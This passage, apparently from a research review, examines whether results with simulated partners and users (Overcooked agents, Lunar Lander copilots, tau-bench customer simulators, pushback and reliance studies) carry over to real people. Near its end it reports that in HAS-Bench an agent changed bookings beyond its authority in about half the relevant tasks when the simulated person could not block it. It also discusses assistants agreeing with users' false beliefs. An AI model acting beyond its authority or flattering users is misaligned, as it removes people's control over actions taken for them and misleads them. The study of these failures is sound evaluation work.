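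The result with people also depends on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 of a planned 300 games, some because the player did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the player mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that players in the second group were testing where the agent would fail. With those uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play is not quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the agents cooperate with willing partners. But the clone never obstructs an agent to test it, so the exclusions also made the people more like the simulated partner.

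### Simulated pilots with chosen defects

The direction of a result has also held in shared control. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with a main engine and two side thrusters. The copilot doesn't know where the site is, so it has to infer this from the player's key presses. It estimates the long-run value of each action, discards the poor ones, and takes the remaining action closest to the player's. If Q(*a*) is the value of action *a* above that of the worst action, the copilot keeps the actions for which

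Q(*a*) ≥ (1 − α) × Q(best action).

When α is 0, the copilot always takes the action it considers best. When α is 1, it always obeys the player.

Reddy and colleagues first tested it with simulated pilots, each with a known defect. The laggy pilot plays optimally, but at each step it has an 85% chance of repeating its previous action, so it holds each decision for about 0.13 seconds on average. The noisy pilot picks an action at random 30% of the time. The sideways pilot fires the side thrusters towards the site and never uses the main engine.

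| Simulated pilot | Landed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Crashed, alone | Crashed, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sideways | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Without a pilot, the copilot landed at the site only 3% of the time and crashed 16% of the time.

Twelve people then each flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, in counterbalanced order. Each person landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The teams of person and copilot both landed and crashed more often than the copilot alone. The laggy pilot's team showed the same trade-off in simulation, but with a much smaller increase in crashes.

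The sizes of the two benefits aren't comparable, because Reddy and colleagues changed both the game and the copilot. The standard game was too hard for people, so they made the spacecraft's legs sturdier. They also used each person's flights to adjust the copilot to that person.

Only the simulation showed how the copilot's training should depend on the pilot's defect. A copilot trained with the sideways pilot landed 46% of its flights with that pilot, while copilots trained with the laggy pilot, the noisy pilot or no pilot landed at most 10%. With the laggy pilot, all four copilots landed between 29% and 38% of their flights. The best setting of α also differed between pilots, at 0 for the sideways pilot and about 0.5 for the other two. Learning this with people would have taken thousands of flights. The trial with people set α to 0.6 for everyone whenever they gave a command, so it doesn't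 show whether people need different settings too.

Other findings came only from people. Some felt that the copilot was inconsistent and stabilised the spacecraft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. In a small second study, four people had to land a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's location but no information about which object to point at. When flying alone, people gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight, but with the copilot they first turned the camera towards the object and then mostly left the flying to the copilot. The simulated pilots could not have discovered this division of labour because their rules were fixed.

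Schaff and Walter later developed a copilot that makes the smallest correction needed to keep a flight within set limits, such as avoiding a crash. It improved overall performance with both simulated and human pilots, in Lunar Lander and in a simulated drone task. But a reviewer of their paper pointed out that people in the drone task ran out of time more often with the copilot, and that participants complained that it responded slowly to their commands.

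### Does the ranking stay the same?

In studies that compare more than two agents, the agent that scores highest in simulation has usually also scored highest with people. The newest comparison, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, introduced CECP, a method that trains partners by self-play in many generated kitchens, then trains an agent to work with all of them in kitchens of the same kind. CECP had the highest average score with clones of human players across the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in those kitchens and most of its rivals had.

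CECP also scored significantly higher than each of the five rival methods with people, who rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. This is good evidence that CECP still wins with people, but the paper's statistical tests all compare CECP with a rival, so they don't show whether the rivals ranked in the same order as they did with simulated partners. Each person played in only one of two kitchens, so a change in that order could come from the choice of kitchens as well as from the change of partner.

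*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), an earlier study, reports scores for every agent. The researchers trained a series of partners to play well with copies of themselves but badly with the earlier partners, so that each would find a new way of dividing the work. Partners trained this way can meet that goal without finding one, by detecting when they are not playing with a copy and then making bad moves. The full method, CoMeDi, prevents this with practice games that switch without warning to playing with a copy.

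The researchers compared CoMeDi with a version that lacked this safeguard, with an agent trained by self-play, and with ADAP, whose training partners only had to choose different actions from each other. They turned to people because they couldn't write convincing human-like partners for Overcooked, partly because people adapt. Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each agent in each of two kitchens. The table compares their average number of soups with the scores the agents earned with a simulated partner, itself an agent trained with a clone of human play:

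| Agent | Cramped Room, simulated | Cramped Room, people | Coordination Ring, simulated | Coordination Ring, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.91 | 4.72 | 3.43 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without the safeguard | 4.46 | 4.28 | 1.81 | 2.48 |
| Self-play | 4.51 | 3.68 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| ADAP | 2.77 | 3.36 | 1.10 | 2.24 |

CoMeDi came first in every column. Self-play came second with two simulated partners in both kitchens, but with people it dropped to third in Cramped Room and last in Coordination Ring. The drop in Cramped Room is fairly convincing, because the version without the safeguard did significantly better than self-play with people. In Coordination Ring, the bottom three scores with people are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

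CoMeDi's lead over self-play was larger with people than with the simulated partner, rising from 0.40 to 1.04 soups in Cramped Room and from 1.05 to 1.60 in Coordination Ring. This goes against the guess that people make up for self-play agents' weaknesses by adapting to them. But people may not have had time in two short games to learn a self-play agent's habits. The simulated partner was also a trained agent rather than a clone, so it may have played unusually well with another trained agent. Sarkar and colleagues didn't measure adaptation, so we don't know how much people adapted.

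The agreement about first place should be treated with some suspicion, because the winner in all three Overcooked studies was the kind of agent the researchers were arguing for. A method that wins in simulation but loses with people is harder to publish, so published studies probably make simulation look better at predicting the winner than it is. Researchers have less reason to care about the order of the other agents, and in the CoMeDi study that order changed between simulated and human partners.

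### How large is the lead?

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the closest look at the size of an agent's lead because it reports scores for the same four methods with both clones and people. Each method trains a varied group of partners, then trains an agent to work with all of them. Fictitious co-play includes earlier, less skilled versions of the partners. The maximum-entropy method rewards variety within the group, and trajectory diversity rewards partners whose games unfold differently. The paper's own method, hidden-utility self-play, gives some partners private preferences, such as for putting onions in the pot or against making deliveries.

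The researchers recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. In earlier trials, players felt uncomfortable with much faster agents and could add little to the score, so the researchers inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's steps. Volunteers could first try all four agents for as long as they liked, and then played 24 scored games. They could therefore do much of their adapting before scoring began, which brings the results closer to a total effect. But everyone practised with all four agents, so habits learned with one could affect scores with another.

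Clones were available for three of the kitchens. These are the average scores with the agent in the first of the two starting positions, where one onion soup is worth 20 points:

| Method | Asymmetric Advantages, clones | Asymmetric Advantages, people | Coordination Ring, clones | Coordination Ring, people | Counter Circuit, clones | Counter Circuit, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 282.8 | 339.3 | 161.3 | 185.0 | 95.9 | 127.7 |
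| Maximum entropy | 291.7 | 329.7 | 161.8 | 193.3 | 108.8 | 136.9 |
| Trajectory diversity | 289.3 | 329.0 | 150.8 | 184.7 | 60.1 | 112.6 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 300.3 | 336.0 | 160.0 | 185.5 | 107.4 | 158.0 |

The agents were slower in the games with people, so their relative scores are more informative than their absolute scores. In Counter Circuit, the trajectory-diversity agent scored 55% as much as the maximum-entropy agent when both played with clones, and 82% as much when both played with people. People may have learned to make up for a weak partner. They may also have been better partners from the first game, since Carroll and colleagues' clones played much worse than an average person in this kitchen.

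The simulation also failed to show an advantage of the hidden-utility agent, which scored level with the maximum-entropy agent when playing with clones but about one soup higher with people. It passed onions over the middle counter more often than the other agents did, and people could evidently use this. The clones may not have revealed the advantage because their range of play was narrow. In Asymmetric Advantages, fictitious co-play went from last place with clones to first with people, but the four scores with people are so close that their order means little.

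The other two kitchens have tomatoes as well as onions, and no clones existed for them, so the researchers wrote simple partners by hand. In Distant Tomato, one of these kitchens, a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, the hidden-utility agent scored 278, while the other three agents kept adding onions and scored between 16 and 23. With people, the hidden-utility agent had no such lead, scoring 332 while the others scored between 327 and 351. Onion soup is quicker to make in this kitchen, and people who want a high score can go along with an agent that keeps making it. The researchers had anticipated this, so they also asked people to rank the agents after the free practice.

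In the second tomato kitchen, Many Orders, simulation instead understated the hidden-utility agent's advantage with people. The agent scored 325 with a scripted partner that added tomatoes and delivered soups, about the same as the best other agent. With people, it scored 384, while the others scored between 312 and 322. It regularly collected soups from a middle pot that the other agents mostly ignored.

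The result with the stubborn tomato cook may still be correct for the few people who behave that way. Suppose one person in 20 insists on tomatoes throughout, and the agents do equally well with everyone else. The hidden-utility agent would lead by about 255 points with that person, but by only about 13 points on average. Scores in Distant Tomato varied so much that a trial with 12 people could easily miss a difference of that size.

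## Do results with simulated users hold with people for conversational assistants?

In Overcooked, researchers can have a person and a simulated partner cook in the same kitchen and count the soups they make. For a conversational assistant, the closest equivalent is to give people the same instructions a simulated user would get. Two 2026 studies did this with customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

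Whether the results hold depends on what a company wants to know. As in the games, a simulation can get the success rate wrong and still rank the agents correctly. It can also get the rate right but produce different failures from those that occur with people. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60% of people and 60% of simulated customers. With people, it fails because they leave out an order number. Simulated customers always give the number, and the agent fails with them because it miscalculates refunds. A company relying on the simulation would work on the refund calculations instead of the problem with missing order numbers.

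### How often does the agent succeed?

The larger study is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

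The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble with complex instructions rather than to greater realism. That seems right for at least one model, which sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

The paper's abstract says that simulated users inflate success, which is true of most general-purpose models but leaves out part of the error. To look more closely, the researchers sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated

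Σ (*n*b / *N*) × |*p*sim(*b*) − *p*human(*b*)|,

where *n*b is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total, and the two *p*'s are the success rates with simulated users and with people. A simulator that is 20 points too low on the hard half of the tasks and 20 points too high on the easy half has the right overall rate, but an average gap of 20 points by this formula.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper gives a gap of 58 points in one table and 34 in another. Since no simulator raised the overall success rate by more than about 14 points, even the smaller figure means GPT-3.5-turbo made the agent look worse than it was on some tasks. The two tables also differ on other models. MiniMax-M2.5 has the smallest gap in one (9 points) and one of the largest in the other (19 points), so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a simulator.

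*Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the agent and had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each do four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers chose the tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% on these 18 tasks, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

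The overall error was 5 points, but the average gap within the six difficulty levels was 15 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had never solved with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved in three simulated runs out of five. The researchers conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones.

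Some of this pattern probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, it will fail all five runs 17% of the time, and the task will look impossible. In another five runs with the same simulated customer, the agent would probably solve it once or twice. The agent's success rate should therefore rise on tasks chosen because it always failed, and fall on tasks chosen because it always succeeded, whoever the repeat runs are with. Comparing people with a fresh set of simulated runs would have removed this effect. The effect doesn't explain the 21-point gap on the moderate tasks nearly as well, although that gap comes from only three tasks.

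The same problem affects a test in which the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and the researchers took this as a sign that the prompt matters. But even if nothing in the test changed, a task with a true success rate of 60% would land on a different level in about three out of four repetitions.

The two studies agree more than their abstracts suggest. In both, the usual simulated success rate is somewhat higher than the rate with people, and the errors on particular tasks are larger than this overall difference. Neither offers a correction that a company could apply to its own results, because the error depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent solved 67.0% of all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking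 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The human figures also depend on how the studies were run. All the participants were playing a part, and someone with no real parcel to return may give up sooner than a customer, or follow the instructions more patiently. In the larger study, the researchers kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the part well. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Real customers aren't screened this way, so the 63.6% may be too high for them.

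### Whose success rate does the simulation predict?

A single simulated success rate can be nearly right for one group of people and wrong for another. *Lost in Simulation* had about 40 participants in most of its groups. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Success with people | Average gap from the simulation across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
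| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rate of 50% is close to the rate for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

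All the speakers of Standard American English in the study were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so dialect may not be the only cause. The researchers also didn't test which features of people's messages caused the agent's errors.

The poor match for Indian participants is less certain. Each group in the table had only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so even a perfect simulation would show an average gap of around 7 points by chance. The order of India, Kenya and Nigeria is therefore uninformative. The differences in success between countries were also not significant.

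Giving the simulated customer a name and a home city had mixed results. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but raised the overall success rate to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% for real Indian participants. A Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the gap by 8.6 points.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that people often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of the database and the agent's messages. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. People therefore judged the agent successful about as often when it had failed the benchmark as when it had passed.

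When people and the benchmark disagree, either can be wrong. A customer who hears that an exchange has gone through can't see that the agent ordered the wrong lamp, and the benchmark's own answers have sometimes been wrong. A simulation that matched the 63.6% exactly would be useful for predicting how the benchmark scores the agent's conversations with people, but we would learn little from it about whether those people leave satisfied.

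Researchers can instead ask the simulated user for its opinion of the agent. In this study, they had language models fill in the participants' survey about the same conversations, and examined GPT-5.1's answers in detail. On a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. These differences wouldn't affect a ranking of agents if they were the same for every agent, but the study couldn't check this because people had rated only one.

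### Do the same things go wrong?

For *Lost in Simulation*, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by task difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

With people, failures came more often from the customer misunderstanding the task or following only part of it than from the agent's own mistakes. A company that had only the simulated conversations would conclude that the agent's mistakes were the main problem. Some failures caused by customers are still worth fixing in the agent, which could ask a customer who has mentioned only one of two items whether there is anything else to return.

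The agent also made a different mix of errors with simulated users than with people. It left out or misreported information that the customer needed in 31.4% of the simulated conversations, but in only 12.2% to 23.6% of those with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of the simulated conversations and 7.6% to 13.3% of those with people.

One reason may be that simulated customers make things easier for the agent. In one task in the larger study, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. GPT-4o gave the first two in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after the agent failed to find the account, and needed eight turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three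 words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to use accusing language.

These counts come from lists of words and patterns. They cover all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent, so they don't measure how people react to mistakes. The difference in length also depends on the setup, because *Lost in Simulation* found that simulated and human customers wrote messages of about the same length and took a similar number of turns.

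The larger study tried to correct this behaviour on 50 tasks by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, and the share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to people's 32%. But it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people, and the average gap in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. A simulated customer can therefore become more like people in some respects while predicting the agent's success less well, as Bernard and Balog also found.

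### A simulated user who corrects its own opinion

Companies also need to know how users respond when an assistant disagrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked for WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. For 1,777 of them, Huang could compare the real user's reply with a simulated user's.

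Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. The simulated user, based on the model GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. If a simulated user were always 10 points too argumentative, the excess would cancel out when we subtract one agent's results from another's. But this simulated user didn't push back more after challenges, so comparing an agent that challenges more with one that endorses more would leave out the additional pushback the first would get from people.

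What did affect GPT-6 Luna was whether the assistant was right. Huang had a language model judge this and split the results accordingly:

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
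| Endorsed the user's position, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken. A company that used such a simulated user to test whether its assistant flatters people would get misleading results. When the assistant agrees with a user's false belief, the simulated user will often object, giving the assistant a chance to correct itself, while most real users will keep the false belief.

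Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than people did, after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, but it did push back more when the assistant disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to people, pushing back after 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of endorsements in a sample of about 200 conversations. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of how real users had replied to similar challenges or endorsements made it less argumentative but no more responsive to disagreement.

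Language models did all the labelling in this study, and the main result depends on what they counted as pushback. When challenged, GPT-6 Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread the request. If all such replies count as pushback, GPT-6 Luna's response to disagreement is about as large as real users' (18 points versus 15). Its tendency to react to the assistant's mistakes remains under either definition and is the better-supported finding. Assistants also don't challenge people at random, so the users they challenged may have differed from those they endorsed before the assistant replied.

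### Do simulated users put assistants in the right order?

Neither τ-bench study can answer this question, because people met only one agent in each. The researchers behind the larger study repeated part of it with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers. Their findings about behaviour do suggest how a ranking could go wrong. Suppose one agent asks for missing details and another guesses them (the numbers are invented):

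| | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that asks | 70% | 78% |
| Agent that guesses | 60% | 80% |

People leave out details, so asking questions helps. The simulated customers give every detail at the start, so the first agent gains nothing by asking and the second has nothing to guess. Both success rates are higher than they would be with people, but the second agent's is inflated much more, which changes the agents' ranking. User drift could also change the ranking if the simulated customer became more patient with one agent than with the other.

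The most favourable evidence on ratings comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which contains 909 conversations between people and assistants about mathematics and writing documents. The researchers gave simulated users a profile of a person's background and writing style. Ratings of assistants by the best of these simulated users agreed fairly well with human judgments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.7 on both tasks, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

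If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means that the two orderings agree on about three pairs out of four. That would be quite good for individual conversations, since averaging over many of them removes much of the chance disagreement. It would be less reassuring for assistants, because the pairs in the wrong order are most likely to be close rivals, which are the ones a company most needs a test to compare. The researchers then used the best simulated user for each task to compare 18 assistants.

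*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct check, although it is mainly about training. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was a larger model prompted to play a person. Another was the same larger model after fine-tuning on what people had written in WildChat. Language-model judges scored each practice conversation, and the assistant learned to raise its score.

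They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. At each of at least five turns, a participant read both replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores (out of 100) in simulated conversations:

| Assistant | Score with the prompted user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Chosen by people over the original |
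|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same simulated user tested it, but people did not prefer it to the original (95% interval for its win rate, 46.5% to 54.9%). They did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, both to the original and to the other trained assistant, over which they chose it 57.3% of the time. A test with the prompted user would have shown no difference between the two trained assistants.

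The fine-tuned user separated them and ranked the right one first. But it also showed a 12-point improvement from training with the prompted user, which people didn't notice. The simulated users may not have caused this mismatch, since the scores came from the judges used to train the assistants. People's tasks were also narrower than the simulated ones. Because both assistants continued from whichever reply the person had chosen, the study compares their replies within a shared conversation, not what a person would achieve with either one alone.

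Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted user. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests, and language models scored the responses using a checklist for each request. The assistant that had practised with the plain prompted user beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting each practice conversation with a real person's first message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities raised it to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model as the prompted user did not improve the result significantly, while using a larger fine-tuned user raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

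At least on this test, data from real people helped more than a model that was better at playing the user. But training with prompted users can also produce an assistant that helps people, as Pranav M R and colleagues found. They rewarded the assistant for recovering hidden details, and that reward is harder to inflate than a judge's rating.

A comparison between two versions of an assistant often comes down to a single feature, such as how confident it sounds. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an assistant's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five subjects, and the wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Averaged over the subjects, these are the percentages who relied on the answer, with two open models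 in place of the people:

| Certainty | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87 | 43 | 35 |
| Moderate | 54 | 33 | 22 |
| Weak | 9 | 11 | 0 |

Both models put the three levels of certainty in the right order, so a designer could have learned from either that confident wording makes people rely on an assistant more. But the difference in reliance between strong and weak certainty was 77 points for people and only 32 and 35 for the models. A company that used either model to estimate the danger of an assistant sounding sure of a wrong answer would greatly underestimate it.

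Across all 15 combinations of subject and wording, the models' reliance rates had rank correlations with people's of 0.84 and 0.87. A rule that ignores the subject and uses only people's average for each level of certainty reaches 0.94, so a model can get a high correlation here by responding only to the wording. The models did badly at predicting differences between subjects. When answers expressed strong certainty, people relied on 90% of those about college mathematics and 83% of those about law, while Qwen2.5-72B relied on 55% and 2%. Over all such comparisons, Mistral Small was off by 8.3 points on average and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.6, while assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by 4.6.

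Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. The human figures are also uncertain, because under the simplest assumptions only 8 of the 30 differences between subjects are clearly larger than chance would produce.

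## What may be claimed about real people after a simulated study?

Suppose the calendar company has tested both assistants with simulated users who have the habits of version A users, and version B scored 5 points lower. A single transcript is enough to support telling management that version B sometimes moves a meeting to the wrong day. The company would need a good deal of evidence from real people before predicting that the share of meetings staff get right will be 5 points lower with version B, and in this example that prediction would be false once staff had got used to version B.

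The table lists four claims that a company might want to make, starting with the one that needs the least from people:

| Claim | What the simulation supplies | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fail in a given way | A recorded example | A check that people could cause the same situation |
| A mechanism works for users of a stated kind | The effect with such users, with the mechanism on and off | Evidence that such users exist, and how common they are |
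| One agent will beat another with people | A prediction of the winner | A trial of both agents, or a good record of predictions for similar pairs |
| It will win by a given amount | A rough first estimate | Measurements with both agents, from enough people to fix the size |

A claim that an agent can fail needs little evidence because it isn't a claim about how often the agent fails. In HAS-Bench, the agent went beyond its authority in about half of the relevant tasks when the simulated person couldn't block its actions. That person may have been unlike a real customer, but an agent that changes a booking without approval has broken the rule whoever the user is. Failures that follow a strange message are more doubtful. If an assistant breaks down only after a simulated user sends the same request eleven times, the company should search its logs for people who do that before it spends a month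 on a repair.

Simulation gives much less support to the claim that an agent won't fail. If a failure never appears in 500 independent runs, its rate with that simulated user is probably below 0.6%, but real people who behave differently may trigger it often.

A researcher who claims that a mechanism works has to specify for whom. The Overcooked study with the frozen partner supports a claim about partners who wait half the time and never learn the agent's routes. Only recordings of people can show how many players are like that. Describing users by what they do helps, because the company can count how many of its staff send loose requests. It can't count how many resemble "a busy 45-year-old manager" in whatever respects affected the language model's output.

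A simulator's record of correct predictions could in principle replace a trial when the claim is only about which agent wins, but the record would have to be long. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, re-ran ten published studies of assistants with language models as the participants, and report that they reproduced the core conclusions. But a simulator that gets only three conclusions in four right would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. The models may also have read the ten papers during training. A record built on familiar designs is also least useful for judging a design that asks people to work in a new way.

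A claim about the size of a lead needs the most evidence, because differences measured with simulated users have sometimes been far from those measured with real people, even when both had the same sign. A trial just large enough to show that B is better may still leave the company unsure whether the gain is 2 points or 20.

### Why simulate first?

Even a simulator that can't support the stronger claims may save a lot of trials with people. Suppose the company has 100 ideas for changing its assistant, and 10 of them would really help people. If 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 do well in simulation, the company has to try only 35 ideas with people instead of 100.

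How much it saves depends on how many bad ideas get through. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines language models as participants in behavioural experiments. In the largest replication it discusses, of 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. At rates like these, 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 others would pass, so the company's list would only shrink from 100 ideas to 83.

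That comparison is a little harsh, because some of the original experiments were probably too small to detect real effects, and answering a questionnaire is different from using an assistant. Still, Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks, and that models are least reliable on small effects. In one set of four experiments, simulation gave the right sign for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones. The company would do better to use simulation to reject ideas that fail by a wide margin than to rank ideas with similar scores.

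Simulation can also make the hypothesis for the following trial more specific. If B does worse only with users who word their requests loosely, the company, which might otherwise have counted only the meetings, should also record how people word their requests on the first day and again after a month. It can also write down in advance that it expects B's score to rise as the wording improves.

Simulating users first spares participants the failures of bad versions and lets researchers train an assistant without collecting private conversations. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 personas to train an assistant that decides for itself when to offer help. They then tested it with 34 people, who more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses. Satisfaction and trust also rose over several sessions as the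 assistant adjusted to each person, though some of that rise may have come from people getting used to the assistant.

Medical regulators have already accepted a simulator for part of this work. An "artificial pancreas" for people with type 1 diabetes, who lack insulin, uses an algorithm to control an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer simulator with 100 virtual children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults in place of animal trials of such algorithms (Kovatchev, *Diabetes Technology*, 2012). Human trials of a system designed entirely in simulation began three months later. But Kovatchev stresses that simulation can't replace clinical trials and that good simulated results don't guarantee good results in patients. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*,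 add that the regulator accepted it for a single meal only. The virtual patients' parameters stay fixed, so results over several meals would be unrealistic. Later trials with people also showed much more frequent low blood sugar than the simulator had, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, and the developers revised the model using new human data. Designers of simulated users could also use simulation before trials with people, but nobody has equations of that quality for how office workers word their requests.

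### Choosing designs by their simulated scores

All of these savings come from choosing among designs, which creates a problem that a single comparison doesn't have. A design's simulated score is its real quality plus an error caused by the simulator's flaws. The design with the highest score is probably good, but the error probably also raised its score.

Suppose 20 designs differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulator's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the top-scoring design will score about 7.9 points above the average on average, but only half of that lead will be real. More simulated conversations won't remove the other half, because it comes from how the simulated users behave and not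 from chance. If the designs' real quality has a standard deviation of only 1 point, just a tenth of the winner's lead will be real.

Training can make this worse because it repeatedly adjusts the agent towards whatever scores well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* warns that differences between simulated users and people may lead developers to optimise agents in the wrong direction. For example, Suh and colleagues' assistant scored much higher with the prompted user it was trained with, but people didn't prefer it to the original.

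Simulation can also wrongly reject designs that work well only after people adapt. A company that builds its simulated users from A's logs will drop version B, for example. This mistake is harder to discover than a wrong approval, because a trial with people will expose a bad design that simulation favoured, but a rejected design never gets a trial. The simulator's record will then look better than it is, because the company has checked it only on designs that passed. In the example with 100 ideas, simulation rejects two good ones. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice, since researchers have little reason to test a design with people after discarding it.

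One remedy is to use several simulators with different flaws. If four simulators had independent errors, averaging their scores would halve the standard deviation of the error, and 80% of the winner's lead among the 20 designs would be real instead of 50%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, only 62% of the lead would be real. Four prompted language models may do no better than this, because they share habits such as being polite and giving full details at once. A hand-written program, a model trained to imitate recorded users and a prompted model are more likely to have different errors. But they may all reject version B if none of them can learn.

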